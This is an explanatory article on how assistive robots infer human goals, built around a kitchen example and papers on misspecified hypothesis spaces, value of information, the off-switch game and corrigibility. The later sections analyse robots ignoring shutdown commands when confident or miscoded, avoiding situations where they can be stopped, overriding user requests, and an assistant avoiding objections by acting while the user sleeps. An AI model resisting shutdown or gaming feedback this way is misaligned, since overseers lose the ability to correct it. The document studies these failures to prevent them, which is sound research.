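Suppose the person in the kitchen wants her bills left on the table, where she will remember to pay them, but is glad to see old newspapers go. Neither of the assistant's two goals, "cleared" and "left", describes this. The assistant's *hypothesis space*, the set of goals it can consider, is *misspecified*, meaning her true goal isn't in it. A better reaction model can't fix this, because the assistant can only move probability between two wrong goals.

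In a home, it is probably normal for none of the goals an assistant considers to fit. No designer can list everything a stranger might care about in her own kitchen. Hadfield-Menell warned that a robot whose model omits something she cares about will keep making mistakes however long it learns. So an assistant needs some way to notice that its list is incomplete.

### Why probabilities over the list don't help

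An assistant that keeps a probability for each goal, instead of a single best guess, can hold back when it is unsure, but it can still miss that none of the goals fits. Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other. If the reaction was unlikely under every goal, dividing by the total removes that information. A reaction with probabilities of 4% and 0.5% under two goals changes the odds exactly as much as one with probabilities of 40% and 5%.

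Say the assistant clears the table on ten evenings, five with bills on it and five with newspapers. She objects on every evening with bills and says nothing on the others. (To get a full log, assume the assistant keeps clearing whatever it believes. Under its earlier rule, it would have stopped after her second objection at the latest, and the newspapers would have piled up from then on.)

With the original reaction model, these ten reactions multiply the odds in favour of "left" by about 3,300. The assistant ends up more than 99.9% sure that she wants all her papers left, although it did what she wanted on half of those evenings.

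The divisor in Bayes' rule is small when none of the considered goals predicted the reactions well, so it can serve as a warning. However, any particular sequence of ten reactions is improbable even under the right goal, so a small divisor means little without something to compare it with.

### Letting the robot doubt the whole list

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, supply a comparison. They allow for the possibility that what the person did has nothing to do with any goal on the list. The means is β, which in the noisily rational model sets how reliably a person picks good actions. Designers usually fix β in advance. Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the goal, so the robot's belief covers every combination of the two:

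new b(θ, β) = P(input | θ, β) × b(θ, β) / P(input)

The input is whatever the person does to guide the robot, such as a push. If one of the goals explains the input well, the probability concentrates on that goal and a high β. If none does, the probability spreads over all the goals at low values of β. Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's *situational confidence*.

When β is close to zero, input barely changes the probabilities of the goals, so the robot learns little from input it can't explain and doesn't need a separate rule for ignoring it. The candidate θ vectors must all have the same magnitude. Doubling every weight in θ has the same effect as doubling β, so without this condition the robot couldn't compare one goal's β with another's.

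In their household example, a robot arm carries cups too high. The person pushes it down towards the table, but none of the robot's goals involve the table. Suppose, for illustration, that its only feature is distance from a laptop. Her push will usually also move the cup a little nearer to the laptop or further from it, and an ordinary learner will treat that accidental change as evidence of how far from the laptop she wants the cup. For a robot that infers β, the push is a poor fit with any preference about the laptop, so it barely changes the weight on that feature.

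Bobu and colleagues suggest that when β is low, a robot that shares a task with someone could stop and ask for clarification. They suggest that one that works near a person and receives only occasional corrections could discard the push and carry on. Discarding the push seems risky, because even a push that no listed goal explains suggests that the person dislikes something about the current plan, and a robot that carries on regardless gives her a reason to stop pushing. In the kitchen, where leaving the papers does no harm, the assistant should at least stop clearing when it can't explain an objection.

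### Judging a push in real time

Updating a belief over every combination of θ and β is too slow while someone is holding the arm, so for pushes Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut based on wasted effort. The robot looks at how the push changed the features on its list, then computes the gentlest push that would have changed them by the same amount:

estimated β = k / (2λ × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is her push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, k is the number of dimensions a push can have, and λ is how much she is assumed to mind the effort. The double bars mean the size of a push.

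Suppose she pushes down with a force of 10 and, by accident, away from the laptop with a force of 1. A push of 1 would have been enough to change the distance from the laptop, so the difference in the formula is 101 − 1 = 100. If she had pushed away from the laptop with a force of 10 and down with a force of 1, the difference would have been 101 − 100 = 1. The estimated β is a hundred times higher in the second case, where she probably did mean the laptop. (These forces are invented.)

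The robot then turns this estimate into a weight w, roughly the probability that some listed feature explains the push, and uses it to scale the earlier update rule:

new θ = old θ + α × w × (Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r))

This is the same rule as before when w is 1, and the push changes nothing when w is 0. To learn how the estimate relates to w, the robot needs example pushes whose purpose is already known. Bobu and colleagues could collect these because they told people what to correct, but they have no automatic way to calibrate. A home assistant would need something similar, such as a few evenings when its user explained her objections.

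### Demonstrations from twelve people

Bobu and colleagues first tested the idea on full demonstrations. Twelve people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to just above a table, past a laptop. The robot always considered the same three features: how efficient the movement was, how close the cup stayed to the table and how far it stayed from the laptop. The researchers varied what people were supposed to care about.

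| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | Conclusion from one demonstration | Conclusion from all twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | Right goal and high confidence in 10 of 12 cases | Right goal, fairly high confidence |
| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every goal | Lower still |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Sometimes low confidence, sometimes high confidence in "avoid the laptop" | Low confidence, leaning towards "avoid the laptop" |
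| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear winner | Right goal, fairly high confidence |

The third row shows how a missing goal can go undetected. From the new starting position, some of the paths that kept coffee off people's clothes also stayed well clear of the laptop, so a listed goal explained them and the robot had no sign that a goal was missing. Only the demonstrations from people who ignored the laptop and took the shortest path that avoided their body revealed the missing goal. The same could happen in the kitchen if the assistant's list included "leave papers on weekdays" and her bills mostly came on weekdays.

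The last row is close to a false alarm. The robot added up the cup's height at every point along the path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to table level at once and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which scored poorly. More demonstrations helped in both cases, but only because they differed from each other, so twelve copies of one path would have left the robot just as misled.

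### Pushes and a live test

Another 12 people each gave single pushes to change the cup's height, its angle or its distance from a person. The researchers then reran the inference with different features on the robot's list. The estimated β was significantly higher when the list included the feature the person was trying to correct (p = 0.0017). Pushes meant to correct an unlisted feature still changed the listed ones appreciably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned preferences that people didn't mean to express.

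The live test compared a robot that inferred β with one that kept it fixed. Twelve people, ten of them with technical backgrounds, used both robots on four tasks. In two tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each error, the robot's list of features included the relevant one in only one of the two tasks. As in the studies by Losey and colleagues, the researchers chose the goal and showed people the correct motion first.

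When the feature was missing from the robot's list, the robot that inferred β ended significantly closer to the desired features (p = 0.001), and its weights moved around less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was on the list, neither measure differed significantly. A study of 12 people could miss a modest drop in performance from inferring β, but no large one appeared.

In the survey, participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that inferred β (p = 0.0046). As one would expect, they didn't rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, because detecting that a push fits none of the considered goals doesn't reveal what the person wanted.

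### Bills and newspapers

The main limitation Bobu and colleagues acknowledge is that a robot can often explain a person's input fairly well with a goal she doesn't have. It then treats the mismatch as slight noise and doesn't notice that her goal is missing from its list. This gets worse as the list gets richer, since some goal will nearly always fit. The problem arises even for the kitchen assistant, which considers only two goals.

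With two possible reactions, setting β to zero means that she objects half the time, whatever she wants. Call this explanation "random". The assistant can compare it with "left", its favourite, by calculating how probable each makes the log of ten evenings. The answer depends on how often the assistant expects her to object when it displeases her:

| Explanation | Probability of the log if she objects 40% of the time when displeased | Probability of the log if she objects 90% of the time when displeased |
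|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 0.4⁵ × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.00080 | 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0000059 |
| "Random" | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 | 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| "Bills stay, newspapers go" | 0.4⁵ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.0079 | 0.9⁵ × 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.46 |

The assistant that expects objections 40% of the time expected about four in ten evenings and got five, so these reactions are only 1.2 times as likely under "random" as under "left". If it had given "random" a 10% chance at the start and "left" the other 90%, "random" would now have 12%. For the assistant that expects objections 90% of the time, five silences are very hard to explain under "left". The reactions are 165 times as likely under "random", which would raise the same 10% to 95%.

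Expecting few objections was the safe choice against drift, but it also leads the assistant to discount silences it should have treated as evidence about the newspapers. It would need about 250 evenings of the same pattern to reach the factor of 165 that the other assistant reaches in ten.

A better test is to check which evenings drew objections instead of counting the objections. If the objections had nothing to do with the kind of paper, the chance that all five would fall on the five evenings with bills is 1 in 252. The assistant can run this test only if it recorded what it cleared each evening and thinks to compare bills with newspapers. It also has to be careful about how many comparisons it tries, because if it checked a hundred unrelated ways of dividing the evenings into two groups of five, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one would put all five objections in the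 same group by luck.

The last row of the table adds the right goal, "bills stay, newspapers go", to the list. Even with the tolerant reaction model, this goal explains the log about ten times as well as "left". All of that advantage comes from the newspaper evenings, because both goals predict the same reactions to losing the bills.

A factor of ten is useful but not overwhelming. If the assistant had started with 55% on "cleared", 35% on "left" and 10% on the new goal, it would give the new goal 74%. One more silent evening after it cleared newspapers would raise that to 82%. If it had started with a much lower probability on the new goal, such as 1%, it would still favour "left".

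The method also can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong reaction model, as Bobu and colleagues point out. Perhaps she wants all her papers left but only looks at the table on evenings when she has bills to pay. Her silence about the newspapers would then be no evidence that she didn't want them, and an assistant that added the new goal would keep removing newspapers she wanted. Both explanations fit the log equally well, and the quickest way to tell which is right is to ask her.

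### Getting the missing goal from the person

One option is to stop helping and watch. *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) applies this to shared control, in which a person steers a robot and the robot helps with the task it infers she is doing. If none of the intentions on its list can explain her steering, the robot gives back control. It then watches her do the task, learns the new intention and adds it to the list. In a user study, this method outperformed earlier ones when the person's intention was new to the robot.

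Giving back control matters because helping towards the wrong goal would distort the behaviour the robot is trying to learn from. In the kitchen example, the assistant would leave the table alone for a week and see which papers she throws away herself. That takes no effort from her beyond the tidying, but the assistant has to watch more, and it could take a while.

Asking her is faster, but only if the question lets her name a goal the assistant hasn't considered. "Do you want your papers left?" limits her to the goals already on the list, and either answer would mislead the assistant. "What was wrong with clearing the table?" lets her mention the bills. Whether the answer is worth interrupting her for depends on how serious a mistake would be.

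Some preferences are hard to put into one sentence because they depend on the situation. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) presents a method for teaching a robot how context changes what a person cares about. Twelve people used it in person and successfully taught the robot their own preferences. The method showed its largest advantage, up to 15%, when it had only five to ten queries to learn from. That number is realistic for a household, though it is still a lot of questions for one task.

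### Letting a language model propose the distinction

A language model can suggest distinctions that the designer left out. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2026) uses one to work out which details of a demonstration matter, since a demonstration shows how to do a task but not why. *ROSETTA* (Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) turns preferences that people state in their own words into reward code, with a reported average success rate of 87% across 116 preferences. Neither approach requires the designer to list every feature first.

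The method closest to the kitchen problem is FLEX, which Lee, Dennler and colleagues (2026) describe in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*. The researchers, from MIT and New York University, use typed corrections to decide which features belong on the robot's list and demonstrations to decide how much each one matters. After a correction such as "Don't spill on my laptop", the language model GPT-4o edits the list in three steps:

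1. **Add.** The model checks whether the existing features already account for the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance from the laptop, and writes code to compute it.
2. **Generalize.** It states the intention behind the correction in a sentence or two, then widens any feature that the intention covers. Distance from the laptop becomes distance from electronic devices, so the robot also avoids a phone that nobody mentioned.
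3. **Mask.** It goes through the features one by one and removes those that no longer matter.

In Infobae's *El MIT desarrolló un sistema que permite a los robots entender* (2026), Dennler attributes the second step to the many accounts of ruined phones and laptops in language models' training text. The whole process takes about five seconds per correction, according to OKDiario's *Le pidieron a un brazo robótico virtual que no derramara el café*.

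Lee and colleagues first tested FLEX in a simulated grid, where a robot had to avoid hazards such as a hot stove and ignore irrelevant objects such as a fridge. Scores ranged from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. When the list needed all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 and ALGAE, an earlier method that can only add features, scored 0.69. GPT-4o scored 0.78 when asked to rewrite the whole list at once. When the list only needed an addition, ALGAE did as well as FLEX, but the single GPT-4o rewrite scored 0.64. Breaking the edit into steps therefore seems to make the language model more dependable.

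In 105 separate trials of each step, adding still failed 8.6% of the time, generalizing 5.7% and masking 3.8%. If these failures were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error, though not every wrong edit changes the robot's route.

In a second set of simulations, a robot arm carries coffee, a lit candle or a bowling ball through five scenes in a row. In one coffee scene, a phone lies so close to the laptop that avoiding one means avoiding both. The robot's list contains only the laptop, but its path looks right, so the user approves. The mistake appears in the next scene, where the laptop is gone and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The kitchen assistant could earn the same undeserved approval in a week with no bills. Good behaviour and a satisfied user are therefore weak evidence that the list is complete unless the situations have varied.

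The twelve people in the user study typed five corrections in a row with each of three methods: FLEX, ALGAE, and one that starts with a long list of features and only removes them. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both others for understanding what they intended (p = 0.006 and p = 0.031). They also rated it higher than ALGAE for task performance and for not disturbing other parts of the task. FLEX had the highest average ratings for ease of use and collaboration, but those differences weren't significant. People watched the arm only in simulation, because some of the other methods made it move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with demonstrations recorded on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

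These results are encouraging for preferences that most people share. The researchers chose the goals in the user study, and a language model can predict a goal like keeping coffee away from electronics. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. The method also learns from a correction what matters but not how much, so saying "stay even further away from the laptop" doesn't increase the distance.

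"Not the bills!" would be a fair test of the second step. FLEX can widen a feature only to properties that the scene description already gives for its objects. If the description labels both bills and newspapers as "paper", the model might decide that she wants all paper left, the same goal the assistant wrongly assumed before. If it labels the bills as "unpaid", the model might find the right distinction at once. But the model couldn't work out from common sense that she keeps Saturday's newspaper for the crossword.

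A kitchen assistant could use the language model more cautiously than FLEX does, by treating its suggestions as candidate goals instead of edits. The model might generate "bills stay", "anything unpaid stays" and "anything with her name on it stays". The assistant would give each a modest starting probability, then update the probabilities using the stored log. Since the log was also used to generate these goals, it will tend to make them look better than they are, so the fairest test is how well they predict her reactions on the next few evenings. An unpaid bill addressed to someone else in the house would help to distinguish the last two.

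## When to ask, when to act and when to stop

The kitchen assistant's actions each evening affect both how the table looks and whether the assistant gets a reaction that could show that it is wrong.

### One stray objection

Suppose she does want the table cleared, and the assistant follows its original rule with an accurate reaction model. One of her stray objections, which come on 5% of evenings, can then cause lock-in. The effect depends on when the first one comes:

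| Evening of her first objection | Belief in "cleared" before it | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 16% |
| 2 | 70% | 23% |
| 3 | 79% | 32% |
| 4 | 86% | 43% |
| 5 | 90% | 54% |

An objection on any of the first four evenings takes the belief below 50%, so the assistant permanently stops clearing. The chance of at least one objection in those four evenings is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. Two or three later objections close together can have the same effect, which brings the total chance of stopping to about 22%.

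An accurate reaction model doesn't prevent this, because it corrects mistakes only while the assistant keeps clearing. Each decision was the best one for that evening, but the assistant doesn't count what it would learn from an action as a benefit. The robot arm that Losey and colleagues built has the same weakness, since it plans as though its uncertainty were about to end. AssistanceZero's tree search looks further ahead, so it can in principle choose an action for what the player's response would reveal.

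### The price of a question

If she objects on the first evening, the assistant could ask, "Would you like me to clear the table in the evenings?" Suppose she answers truthfully and the interruption is a loss of 1 for her, the same as one wrongly cleared table.

If she says no, the assistant leaves the papers, as it would have done anyway, so asking gains nothing. If she says yes, she gains 1 on every later evening. The assistant puts the chance of a yes at 15.8%, so the expected gain is 0.158 an evening. The total is 0.95 after six evenings and 1.11 after seven, so the expected gain outweighs the bother of asking from the seventh evening.

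Clearing the table again would be a worse way to find out. The expected loss is 0.68 on the first evening alone, and one silent evening would raise the assistant's belief only to 23%. The assistant would need four silent evenings in a row to get back above 50%.

Decision theorists call the benefit of an answer its *value of information*:

value of information = expected value of the best choice after the answer − value of the best choice now

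In the kitchen, let p be the belief in "cleared". Without an answer, the assistant can expect 2p − 1 from clearing or 0 from leaving, whichever is larger. With a truthful answer it can expect p, because it clears only when she wants that. The difference is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the assistant should ask when:

number of evenings the answer will affect × min(p, 1 − p) > cost of the interruption

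Asking is most useful when the assistant is 50% sure of its guess about what the person wants. At 99%, asking every evening would prevent only about one mistake in a hundred evenings. Asking is useless if the answer couldn't change what the assistant does, however uncertain the assistant is.

The rule also favours asking early. If the assistant asks on the first evening, before it has touched anything, the total benefit outweighs the inconvenience of the question from the fourth evening on, even after allowing for what the assistant would have learned from her reactions without asking. One question at the start is therefore well worth asking if the assistant will live with her for years.

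The assistant can also recover from lock-in by asking, provided it allows for changes of mind. With the 2% chance of a changed goal each evening, a belief of 16% rises to 40% over thirty evenings without a reaction. The belief never exceeds 50%, so the assistant never tries clearing again, but after those thirty evenings the benefit of asking would outweigh the burden of the question within three more.

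These calculations depend on how much an interruption bothers her, which nobody has measured in this kitchen. It presumably varies a lot, since the same question is more annoying during a phone call than when she walks past the table, and the tenth question is more annoying than the first. Asking often isn't evidence of good judgement, because a trained assistant may ask only to avoid a penalty for acting wrongly.

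### Between asking and acting

One intermediate option is a small trial that is easy to undo, such as clearing only a corner of the table. If the stakes are a tenth as large, the expected loss at a belief of 16% is about 0.07 instead of 0.68. But a harmless change may also be too small to draw a reaction. If someone who wants her papers left would object to the cleared corner only 10% of the time, the assistant would need 31 evenings without an objection to raise its belief above 50%, compared with four if she objects as readily as before.

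Another option is to announce a plan and wait: "I'll clear the table in ten minutes unless you stop me." This suits an assistant that is probably right. It is a bad idea when the probability is only 16%, because the expected result is −0.36 if she fails to object to unwanted plans as often as she fails to object to unwanted clearing. The assistant should then offer to clear the table and act only if she accepts, since an ignored offer does little harm beyond the interruption.

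Waiting silently makes sense when evidence will arrive by itself, for instance if the assistant can see whether she puts the papers away. In the original example no such evidence ever arrives, so a designer who tells the assistant to wait should also tell it when to stop waiting and ask.

### How well current systems judge the moment

A recent test suggests that systems built on vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, mostly err by doing nothing. *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) connected such models to a robot in simulated homes. The robot watches people go about their day and should step in only when a mistaken belief or an unstated goal is holding someone up. In one scene, a man is wrong about where the apple is. The robot should leave him alone while his mistake makes no difference, then fetch the apple from the refrigerator once he looks for it and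 can't find it.

GPT-5.4 stepped in at the right time in 10.6% of the episodes that called for help, and completed the task in 3.8%. It correctly stayed out of the way in 99.5% of the episodes that didn't call for help, but this is weak evidence of tact because a model can score well on those episodes by rarely stepping in. OneThinker, a video-reasoning model, never stepped in, so it scored 100% for silence and 0% for timely help. Its average of 50% was close to GPT-5.4's 55%.

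The researchers' own system, MindClaw, keeps a table of where things are and where each person believes them to be. It checks whether help is needed only when a separate component determines that the situation calls for a check. MindClaw stepped in on time in about 36% of the episodes that needed help and stayed silent in 99.9% of the others. It completed 14.4% of the tasks with the table and none without it.

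Newer models may do better, but even MindClaw missed most of the moments when someone needed help. The robot in this test could only act or do nothing, so the results don't show whether it would ask at the right times. REVOIR, the conversational system that treats goals as sentences, applies value-of-information reasoning to clarifying questions. Its setting is easier in one respect, because someone already talking to an assistant is less likely to mind a question than someone making dinner.

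### When she doesn't know yet

Asking someone what she wants helps only if she knows. Someone who has just moved into her first flat may not know whether she likes a clear table, and her early requests will be experiments.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study this case. A multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines, is a problem of choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown at first. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

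1. The person asks for an option, based on how the earlier ones turned out.
2. The assistant provides that option or a different one.
3. She finds out how good it was. The assistant never sees this, only what she asks for next.

If she already knew what she liked and only slipped now and then, the assistant could provide whatever she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that its total expected loss would then stay finite however long the game lasted. If she is still learning what she likes, the same policy can leave them both stuck on a worse option. Suppose that keeping the papers in a tray would suit her on eight evenings out of ten, but the first evening she tries it is one of the bad ones. She goes back to asking for the papers on the table, the assistant obliges, and she never finds out that she would have liked the tray. This is lock-in again, except that here both she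 and the assistant are wrong about what she likes.

The assistant can fix this by giving her every option repeatedly, including ones she has stopped asking for, but less and less often over time. Otherwise it gives her what she asks for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the assistant eventually settles on the best option, provided that she most often asks for whatever has worked best so far. In their model the assistant overrides her request to try other options, but in a kitchen it would be better to ask, "Shall we try the tray again tonight?"

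The experiments used simulated people who chose among four options for 50 rounds, with a payoff of 1 or 0 each time. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner. They also tried an assistant whose training assumed that the person already knew the best option and occasionally slipped. The table shows how much each changed the total reward, compared with no assistance:

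| How the simulated person learns | Assistant with the right model of her | Assistant that assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that are promising but uncertain | +2.43 | +1.28 |
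| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

An assistant that assumed the person already knew what she liked did harm in four cases out of five. An assistant with the wrong model of how she learns could also do harm. The near-optimal learner did better without the assistant, which Chan and colleagues attribute to the assistant's imperfect training.

The second row is odd because repeating after a success and switching after a failure is a poor strategy for someone on her own. With help, this person's total shortfall from the best option was 3.5, nearly as good as the 3.2 of the best unassisted strategy. Her next request shows exactly whether the last round went well, so the assistant can use that information to choose strategically for her. Across a dozen variants, the shortfall tended to be smaller when the early requests revealed more about the best option (a correlation of −0.82).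 But when requests serve as a code like this, the pair can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant misreads what she means, as Hadfield-Menell points out in his thesis.

In a variant where the assistant had to choose each round between acting and letting her act, training produced a pattern that a designer could copy. The assistant first tried the options evenly so that she could learn what each was like. Then it let her choose, watched which one she picked, and provided that one from then on. The assistant that assumed she already knew what she liked skipped the first stage. The people in these experiments were simulated, and real tastes also change with the circumstances. Still, the same order seems right for the kitchen. The assistant could spend a few evenings clearing the table, a few leaving the papers where they are and a few putting them in a tray, and only then ask which she prefers.

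### When she says "stop"

If a person objects the next morning to something an assistant did, her objection is evidence about her goal. If she shouts "Stop!" while the assistant is reaching for some papers, she is also giving an instruction, and the assistant has to decide whether to obey, even though it hasn't yet worked out what she meant.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether a robot would have any reason of its own to let a person stop it. The robot has a plan but doesn't know exactly how much the plan is worth to her (U). It can carry out the plan at once without consulting her, tell her the plan and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

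Suppose she always makes the right choice, letting the robot go ahead when its plan is good for her and stopping it when the plan would cause a loss. Then the robot never does worse by waiting for her decision. In the kitchen example, if the assistant is 60% sure she wants the table cleared, clearing it immediately is worth +0.2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the assistant gains 0.4 by letting her stop it. This gain equals the value of information from before, min(p, 1 − p), because telling her the plan amounts to asking her whether she wants it.

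The argument holds only if the robot treats her decision as informative. If it treated use of the off switch as random, waiting for her decision would never be better than following its own best guess.

It also changes if she makes mistakes. When the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is:

gain = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(she overrules its best guess)

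Here π is the probability that she lets the plan go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with the plan's value to her, and E is an average over the robot's belief. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and her decisions closely follow what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if her corrections were random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and she doesn't.

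The kitchen shows how quickly the gain can disappear. Suppose she stops an unwanted plan 40% of the time and a welcome one 5% of the time, the same rates as before. Waiting is then worth 0.95p − 0.6(1 − p), and clearing without asking is worth 2p − 1. The difference is:

gain from waiting instead of clearing = 0.4 − 0.45p

At a belief of 60%, this value is +0.13. It reaches zero at 89%, which the assistant passes after four silent evenings. From the fifth evening on, the assistant calculates that it would do slightly better if she couldn't stop it, and a single objection no longer changes what it does. Both happen because it now treats her objection as a stray remark.

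*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from a message she sends. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The paper leaves repeated interaction, which makes the kitchen assistant so confident, for future work.

### How obedient an assistant should be

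An assistant that always obeys its user won't ignore her out of confidence, but it may serve her less well. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers her preferences from her orders and can disobey. If it infers them correctly, the second robot does at least as well as the first, and the two behave identically only if her orders are always right. The worse her orders are, the more she eventually gains from the robot that can disobey, but the longer that robot takes to learn enough to be useful.

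How well a robot judges when to obey depends on its model of what a person might care about. When Milli and colleagues removed features from that model, the robot became less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than a robot that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features, it was more obedient and still did better than the robot that followed every order. So a designer who is unsure what matters to people should include extra features rather than risk leaving some out.

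An assistant that judges its work by too few features can end up disobeying. Suppose a person tells it to take half the papers from a table, meaning the newspapers, but it considers only how many papers are left. Depending on whether it gives that number a positive or negative weight, its best action is to leave them all or take them all. No weight makes taking half the single best action, so an assistant that simply maximises its estimate of what she wants has no reason to stop at half.

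Milli and colleagues use this to detect missing features. Their robot starts by obeying every order for a set period, which was ten orders in the experiment. For each order, it checks whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about what she wants. With a complete list of features, it nearly always should have, because some goal will fit almost any single order. If it often would have disobeyed, the list is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying indefinitely. In simulations, this check helped when features were missing and did no harm when they weren't. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience.

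### When the robot's model is wrong

The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command in such cases is a feature or a bug. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) makes the case for calling it a bug by working out the effects a single programming error can have.

A robot chooses between a safe option, worth 1 to the person, and a risky one, worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. Only the person knows the risky option's value. In one robot out of ten, a sign error turns the −50 into +54. The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever she orders and however much it learns about her, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Across all robots, she loses 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game, which is more than she can gain from the other 95%. The faulty robot also ignores a shutdown command, because it calculates that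 obeying would mean giving up a reward.

If the designer hard-codes the robot to obey the command, her average rises to +0.9. Sound robots take the safe option when she orders it, and she shuts down the faulty ones. But her average falls below zero again if the robot can avoid situations where she can shut it down, because a faulty robot will avoid them. Carey tries rewarding the robot for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large, even sound robots shut down. If it exactly offsets the robot's expected loss, the result depends on whether avoiding those situations happens to leave the robot slightly worse or slightly better off.

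Carey also finds that the initial period of obedience can fail as a check. A robot might mistakenly record a good action and a bad one under the same label. It would then predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the check, and carry out the bad action from then on. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore the shutdown command forever.

The kitchen assistant can fail in the same way as the faulty robot. Suppose it expects her to object 90% of the time when it is wrong. After three silent evenings it is 99.9% sure that she wants the table cleared, when she actually wants her papers left. If she now says "stop", it treats this as one of the stray objections it expects 5% of the time even when it is right, and it carries on because, according to its model, clearing the table is in her interest.

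### Whether uncertainty can keep an assistant deferential

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game has a further limit, because the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot could learn in other ways, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Critics call the general problem *fully updated deference*. An assistant that expects to learn her goal by watching her, and to pursue it better than she would alone, has little reason to let her stop it in the meantime. Once it has learned all it can, it averages over any remaining doubts and behaves as if it had a fixed goal. A designer can't solve this by making the assistant believe that her behaviour reveals nothing about her goal, because then her saying "stop" would reveal nothing either.

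Defenders of the approach reply that if her true goal is among those the assistant considers and the assistant learns correctly, it will be right by the time it overrules her. They conclude that the real danger is a wrong starting model, and that the argument about deference adds nothing to it. The logic seems correct, but most people want an off switch to protect them in case the starting model is wrong, and this reply gives up that protection.

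A more practical defence is that human preferences are so complicated that a careful assistant should stay unsure about them for years. This is more convincing for a general-purpose assistant than for one with two candidate goals and a table. A designer could also keep the assistant unsure on purpose, but the 2% allowance for a change of mind wouldn't be enough, since the belief would still pass 89%. The allowance would have to be about 4.4%, which assumes a change of mind roughly every three weeks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes a robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

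*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which an assistant in a CIRL game is guaranteed to shut down when it should:

- it knows her values from what it has observed
- it can control whether it shuts down
- she never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed
- it knows everything she has observed that bears on her decision

Only the second condition is easy to arrange in a home. The conditions are sufficient for good behavior, and an assistant might behave well without them, but nobody should rely on that when a stop button has to work.

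### A stop that doesn't depend on the inferred goal

Carey proposes a small, separate module that watches for the shutdown command and can override everything else. It should be simple enough for engineers to verify its code and should work even if the prior, the reward or the list of actions is wrong. The rest of the system should have no incentive to damage or avoid the module, and a small incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one, and the detour example shows why the incentives are the difficult part.

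For a kitchen robot, the module could be a switch that cuts power to the arm, or a detector for the word "stop" that halts the motors before the goal inference receives any input. If the robot obeys every "stop", someone who wants the table cleared loses one clearing on the 5% of evenings when she stops it by mistake, an average loss of 0.05 per evening. Someone who wants her papers left avoids a loss of 1 on 40% of evenings, an average of 0.4 per evening. Obeying every "stop" is therefore worthwhile whenever there is more than a one-in-nine chance that she wants her papers left, whatever the assistant itself believes. Where ignoring a "stop" could do more harm than an unwanted clearing, a much smaller chance is enough.

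The assistant should stop immediately and work out afterwards why she said "stop", preferably by asking her the next day, when she isn't holding its arm. If it only stops and lowers its belief that she wants the papers moved, a "stop" she said by mistake on the second evening would leave them on her table for good.

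## Keeping the assistant from steering the reactions it learns from

The assistant chooses when to clear the table and when to ask the user what she meant by "stop". Both choices affect how she reacts, so an assistant that learns from her reactions can influence what it learns, and sometimes it scores better by doing so.

Finding out what a person wants is easy to confuse with getting a favourable reaction, such as thanks, a thumbs-up or no objection. The two usually go together, because people object less when an assistant gets things right. But people who are asleep don't object either, so an assistant built to avoid objections could clear the table at midnight, whether or not they want it cleared.

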